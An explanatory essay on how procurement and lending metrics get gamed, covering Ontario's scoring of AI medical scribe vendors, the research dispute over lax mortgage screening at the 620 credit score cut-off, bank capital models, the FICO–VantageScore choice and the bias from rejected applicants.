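Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, gave accuracy little weight when it approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, tools that listen to medical appointments and write the notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), accurate notes were worth 20 of the 530 points in the agency's scoring, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. A bid needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for any single criterion, so a tool could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified.

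The accuracy test used two simulated recordings of appointments. Medical professionals compared each vendor's notes with the recordings and found mistakes in the notes of all 20 approved vendors:

- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 9 made something up, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned.
- 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

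Two recordings are too few to measure how often a tool makes mistakes, let alone to verify a rate as low as the one Pieces Technologies advertised. All the vendors also received the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused many of the 12 errors. Still, a tool that gets a prescription wrong in one of two test appointments needs more testing before doctors rely on it.

The vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The auditors warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. They found no evidence that any vendor did this, and judging by the number of mistakes, most vendors probably didn't try very hard. They had little reason to, because only 4% of the score was at stake.

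Some people in the field thought the audit was unfair. Will Falk, a healthcare consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), said the industry had long known that AI scribes from 2024 fabricated information, and that every serious user expects doctors to check the notes. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) also noted that the tools are changing quickly and that the findings cover only those in use up to the summer of 2025. Newer scribes may well make fewer mistakes, but this doesn't justify a scoring system that would have approved a bad one. Doctors' checks are an uncertain safeguard, because official guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but doctors didn't have to confirm in the software that they had.

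Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight in future purchases, arguing that its mandatory requirements already covered accuracy. It agreed to set minimum scores and to consider live demonstrations. Minimum scores without live demonstrations could make matters worse, because vendors that had little to gain from picking their best notes would have more reason to do so if they had to reach a minimum score.

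## Credit scores and lending cut-offs as natural experiments

American mortgage lenders have used credit score cut-offs since the mid-1990s. Their records cover millions of loans and show which borrowers later stopped paying. Economists can therefore compare people who scored just above a cut-off with those who scored just below it, almost as if chance had decided who passed. The scores are simpler than most AI models, but far more money depends on them than on a typical service credit.

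### How a credit score becomes a contract term

A credit score condenses a person's borrowing history into one number. The best-known American score, FICO, comes from the company Fair Isaac, and most people score between 500 and 800. The score ranks people by their chance of having trouble with a debt over the next two years, and it leaves out income and savings.

Lenders often sell a mortgage soon after making it. In a process called securitisation, the buyer bundles thousands of mortgages and sells investors a share of the repayments. Investors never meet the borrowers, so they use hard information to decide what to pay, meaning figures that anyone can verify, such as the credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can also gather soft information, for example that an applicant's employer is about to close, but can't easily prove it to an investor.

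A lender that sells its loans to investors is like a vendor, with the loan as its product and the borrower's credit score as the headline metric. If investors prefer loans with a score of at least 620, that number works like a contracted threshold, and the lender decides what else to check. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders typically had to take a loan back only if it defaulted within three months, so investors bore the later losses.

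### Good ranking with wrong default rates

Vendors of credit scores usually advertise how well a score ranks borrowers. One common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, so guessing gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Another is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest amount, across all possible cut-offs, by which the share of defaulters scoring below the cut-off exceeds the share of reliable payers scoring below it.

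Suppose a model sorts 3,000 borrowers into three equal bands, and twice as many default as it predicted.

| Score band | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| High | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |

If the predictions had been right, the Gini coefficient would have been 0.40 and the KS statistic 31 percentage points. With the actual defaults, both are slightly better, at 0.42 and 33 points. A vendor that had promised a Gini coefficient of 0.40 would therefore have kept its promise, even though the lender loses twice as much money as it planned for. Like the AUC, both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't measure calibration.

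### Just above and just below 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested whether lenders took less care over loans that were easier to sell. They studied subprime mortgages, which go to people with weaker credit records. Lenders sold less than 30% of these loans by value in 1995 and over 80% in 2006.

The test relies on a rule of thumb from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. They had advised caution about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same number, which made a loan at 620 easier to sell than one at 619. A borrower at 620 should be very slightly safer than one at 619, so if lenders check both with the same care, the loans at 620 shouldn't default more often.

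The December 2008 draft of the paper covers more than a million loans that lenders made from 2001 to 2006 and then sold. It focuses on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income, because a loan officer's own enquiries matter most for these. The number of these loans roughly doubled at the credit score cut-off of 620. Loans just above the cut-off were 10% to 25% more likely to default than loans just below it, a difference of 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average default rate of about 5%. Interest rates and loan sizes relative to house values were nearly the same on both sides.

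The number of loans with full documentation doubled at a different cut-off, a score of 600, but default rates just above and below it did not differ significantly. This fits the theory, since a loan officer has less to discover when the file already contains proof of income.

A lender could also have produced the difference by keeping its best loans and selling the rest. Independent lenders provide a test of this explanation because they don't keep loans and so have little reason to sort them this way. Their low-documentation loans just below 620 were still about 15% less likely to default than those just above.

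### Instructions to lenders

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, object that the cut-off was a rule for lenders before investors adopted it. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders, instructing them to do a basic review of applicants who scored above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" one below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance, and both companies built the cut-offs into software that most lenders used. Neither company refused to buy loans made to borrowers who scored below 620.

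A lender might sensibly follow such a rule even if it never sold a loan. Suppose a thorough check costs $300 and catches half of the applicants who would default, and each default costs $10,000. The check saves money only when the risk of default is above 6%. If the risk is 6.1% at a score of 619 and 5.9% at 620, the lender checks only the applicants at 619 and rejects those it catches. The remaining borrowers at 619 default 3.1% of the time, compared with 5.9% at 620.

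To separate the two explanations, we need to know what share of loans lenders sold. The main data used by Keys and colleagues contained only sold loans, so a jump in the number of loans at 620 could mean that lenders made more loans at that score. In a 2011 version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman used records that also include loans the lenders kept. The table shows what happened at each cut-off for loans made from 2003 to 2007. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are not allowed to buy jumbo loans, which exceed a legal size limit.

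| Loans and cut-off | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|
| Within the size limit, 620 | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Within the size limit, 660 | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Jumbo, 620 | +3.4 points | +2.0 points |
| Jumbo, 660 | +3.2 points | not significant |

Defaults jumped at both credit score cut-offs, while the share of loans sold barely moved. If lenders had checked borrowers carelessly because the loans were easier to sell, the share sold should have risen clearly too.

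The two teams also disagree about the evidence from strict laws against abusive lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate bundles that contained loans from those states. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and returned after the states relaxed them. Loans above the cut-off also defaulted less often than loans below it, but only while the laws applied. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws restricted risky lending directly, so defaults might have changed even if sales hadn't. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

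Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and retained loans in their published reply, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*. They maintain that securitisation made lenders less careful with low-documentation subprime loans, and that both the share of loans sold and the time a sale took played a part. A lender that expects to wait longer for a sale runs a greater risk that the borrower will default first. They had argued earlier that Bubb and Kaufman hid this effect by mixing loans for private investors with loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

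Bubb and Kaufman answer that the two markets overlapped, since 18% of the loans within the size limit had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. According to the abstract of their companion paper, the jumps in defaults also appear in loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed.

Both sides accept that lenders checked applicants less carefully above 620 and that more of those borrowers defaulted. Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation for most of the market, because defaults jumped at 620 even where loan sales didn't. The cause is less certain for low-documentation subprime loans. If the lenders were following Freddie Mac's letter, they weren't exploiting the cut-off, because the buyer had told them to check less above it. A buyer that writes a cut-off into its instructions can therefore lower quality just above it without any vendor trying to exploit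 the number.

### What lenders stopped finding out

This kind of problem can arise without a cut-off. Suppose 100 people with the same credit score ask for the same loan. Eighty have secure jobs and a 5% risk of default. The other 20 are about to lose their jobs and have a 40% risk. A loan officer can tell the two groups apart by phoning each applicant, which costs $100 per call.

A lender that keeps its loans will make the calls, because each default costs it $20,000 and each good loan earns only $3,000. Lending to the 20 risky applicants would bring eight defaults and a net loss of $124,000, while all the calls cost $10,000. The lender lends only to the other 80, and four of them default. An analyst who fits a model to these loans will correctly find that borrowers with this score default 5% of the time.

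Now suppose the lender sells every loan at a $1,000 profit, and the price depends only on the score. Making the calls would cost the lender $10,000 and 20 sales, so it earns $30,000 more by lending to everyone without asking.

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender keeps the loans | 80 | 4 | 5% | 5% |
| Lender sells the loans | 100 | 12 | 12% | 5% |

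The model fails because its 5% figure depended on phone calls that the lender no longer makes, even though nobody has falsified a score and the borrowers' files look the same as before. Investors who realise this will pay less for every loan with that score, but the lender still has no reason to call, since no investor can verify what it heard. As in the two-task model, the lender shifts effort away from work that the buyer doesn't pay for.

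Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, found this pattern in subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they began setting interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. In the paper's January 2009 draft, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006.

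The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans, and applied it to later ones. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The gap grew to 14.7 percentage points for 2005 and 25.5 for 2006. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced those two gaps to 8.3 and 15.1 points. A vendor that kept a promise to retrain its model every year would still have predicted far too few defaults. The original model also seems to have become worse at ranking borrowers by risk, since its predictions explained less and less of who defaulted.

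Falling house prices from 2006 also pushed up defaults. To allow for this, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. About half of the error remained. They also used loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales had grown so much, and the average error was close to zero. From 2003 on, the errors were larger for low-documentation loans, where a lender can learn more from a phone call.

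This is good evidence that the link between score and risk changed, and reasonable evidence that lenders' conduct changed it. But no one observed how much loan officers knew about the applicants, and a state average can hide a collapse in one city's house prices. Default models also failed in a period when private securitisation barely existed, so loan sales can't be the only cause of such failures.

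### Banks whose own models set their capital

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so it can absorb losses. Under older rules, the required amount depended on broad categories of loan. Newer rules let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's risk of default, and the supervisor uses the estimate to set the capital requirement. Because capital is expensive, the bank gains from a low estimate.

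A lower risk estimate can free a lot of capital. Under the standard international formula, a bank must hold capital equal to about 9.2% of a typical company loan with a 2% risk of default. If the bank's model puts the risk at 1%, the requirement drops to about 7.4%, which frees about €18 million on €1 billion of loans.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany, where banks adopted the newer rules in stages. Banks systematically underreported risk, especially those with more to gain. In the 2015 version, Behn and colleagues estimated that default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the models had predicted, or 5 to 10 more defaults per 1,000 loans.

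A bank can also predict too few defaults unintentionally, for example if it built its model in good years. But the related study *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability* found no such error for loans still under the traditional approach, where a lower estimate didn't reduce the capital requirement. Haselmann (2016) reports that loans under the new approach defaulted more and carried higher interest rates, even though the models rated them as safer. The higher rates suggest that the banks charged for a risk that their official estimates left out.

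This comes closer to direct evidence of Goodharting than anything known about AI vendors. The payment rule was public, the error appeared where the rule applied and grew with the reward, and actual defaults provided an outside measure. How it happened inside the banks remains unknown. Staff may have deliberately chosen flattering assumptions, or tried several reasonable models and kept the one with the lowest capital requirement. The German supervisor had to approve the models, so expert approval didn't prevent the problem.

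### A choice between two scores

American mortgage lenders can now choose which company's score to use. On 22 April 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that both would accept VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) presents the change as a way to lower costs through competition. MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update* describes an initial rollout limited to 21 lenders. On 3 September, the agency opened the choice to every approved lender, according to The Mortgage Reports. Lenders can still use the older version of FICO, but the newer FICO 10T isn't yet in use for these loans.

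Lenders might use whichever score makes a borrower look better. Suppose each of two scores differs from a borrower's true creditworthiness by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always reports the higher score then overstates creditworthiness by 11 points on average. A borrower who deserves 610 has a 31% chance of reaching 620 on a single score, but a 52% chance on at least one of the two. Real scores draw on the same credit records, so their errors are correlated and the effect would be smaller. A company gets the same advantage by testing several versions of a chatbot and publishing the best result.

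One reply is that a second score can contain real information. The Mortgage Reports notes that a second score may help someone with a short credit history or a FICO score a few points under a lender's cut-off, but that it doesn't change the rest of the borrower's file. A bad debt or a low income would still count against the application.

Another reply is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can adjust their prices and cut-offs for each score. *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file* (Nunes, 2026) reports that they released historical data on 1 July so that lenders could compare the new scores with the old one. Adjusting prices and cut-offs would correct for a score that is too generous to everyone, but not for selection, because the historical data can't show how borrowers perform when a lender has picked the score that favoured them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could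 prevent lenders from picking scores this way by requiring both scores for every loan, which would cost more, or by making each lender commit to one score for a year.

VantageScore says lenders used its model as the only credit score for more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac securitised between 1 May and 31 August. National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* reports that the company didn't say how much of that share came from its largest adopters, which include Rocket Mortgage. The figure can't show whether lenders picked the score because it was higher. It is also too early to judge how the loans perform, because the earliest are about seven months old and researchers usually follow a mortgage for two or three years first.

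### Applicants who never got a loan

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. A vendor can estimate the missing outcomes for rejected applicants in ways that make its model look better than it is.

Suppose a model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 default. Of the 400 rejected applicants, 80 would have defaulted and 320 would have repaid, but nobody knows this.

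| Counting rule | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count only approved applicants | 570 of 600 | 95% |
| Assume every rejected applicant would have defaulted | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
| Use the true outcomes | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because a lender that approved applicants at random would get 89% by the same rule. The 65% could still come from a good model, because if one default costs as much as the profit on several good loans, it makes sense to reject applicants with a 20% risk of default. A buyer that compared vendors on the 95% or the 97% would learn very little about how well each model separates good applicants from bad ones.

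The figures can also mislead when the lender makes exceptions. Suppose loan officers interview some of the 400 low scorers and approve the 50 with the most convincing explanations, and only three of those default. The recorded default rate for low scorers is then 6%. A lender that bought the model and relied on this rate to approve all 400 without interviews would expect 24 defaults but get 80. The model in the phone-call example had the same fault, because the analyst fitted it only to people whom a loan officer had already approved.

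Missing outcomes also complicate the comparison between FICO and VantageScore. The historical data cover loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, and the older FICO score partly determined who got those loans. Many people with low FICO scores are missing from the data, and those included probably had other strengths. This can make the older FICO score look worse at ranking borrowers than it would be among all applicants, and make a rival look better by comparison.

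Credit bureaus can fill part of the gap because they collect records from many lenders, and someone whom one bank rejected may have borrowed from another. Bhide (2017) mentions "unbiased samples of all individuals in bureau databases" as a basis for building scores. These samples still provide little information about people whom every lender turned down.

The most reliable solution is to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants. If the lender in the example did this for 100 of the 400, about 20 would default, and the lender could estimate the group's default rate to within about eight percentage points. With $1,000 loans, this would cost at most $20,000, less the interest from the other 80. With mortgages, it would be far too expensive. Lawyers checking a document search can sample more easily, because reading a document the search rejected takes little time.

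### What American guidance asks of purchased models

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers models that banks buy as well as those they build. It acknowledges that a vendor may not share its code, data or methods, but calls it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. The bank should also keep comparing the model's predictions with outcomes. That comparison would reveal the doubled default rate that the Gini coefficient and the KS statistic did not detect.

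Banks won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring this advice, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving, and they plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

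The bulletin also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Examiners have sometimes asked less about scores a bank bought than about scores it built, so a bank could face fewer questions by buying one. Bhide quotes a guide from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three regulators, which told examiners that they did "not need to obtain more information about the scoring system" if a lender used generic scores.

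The new guidance treats purchased models more seriously, but it doesn't mention rejected applicants. A bank could compare a vendor's predictions with the repayments of everyone it approved, find a close match, and still not know how the model performs on the applicants the bank rejected.
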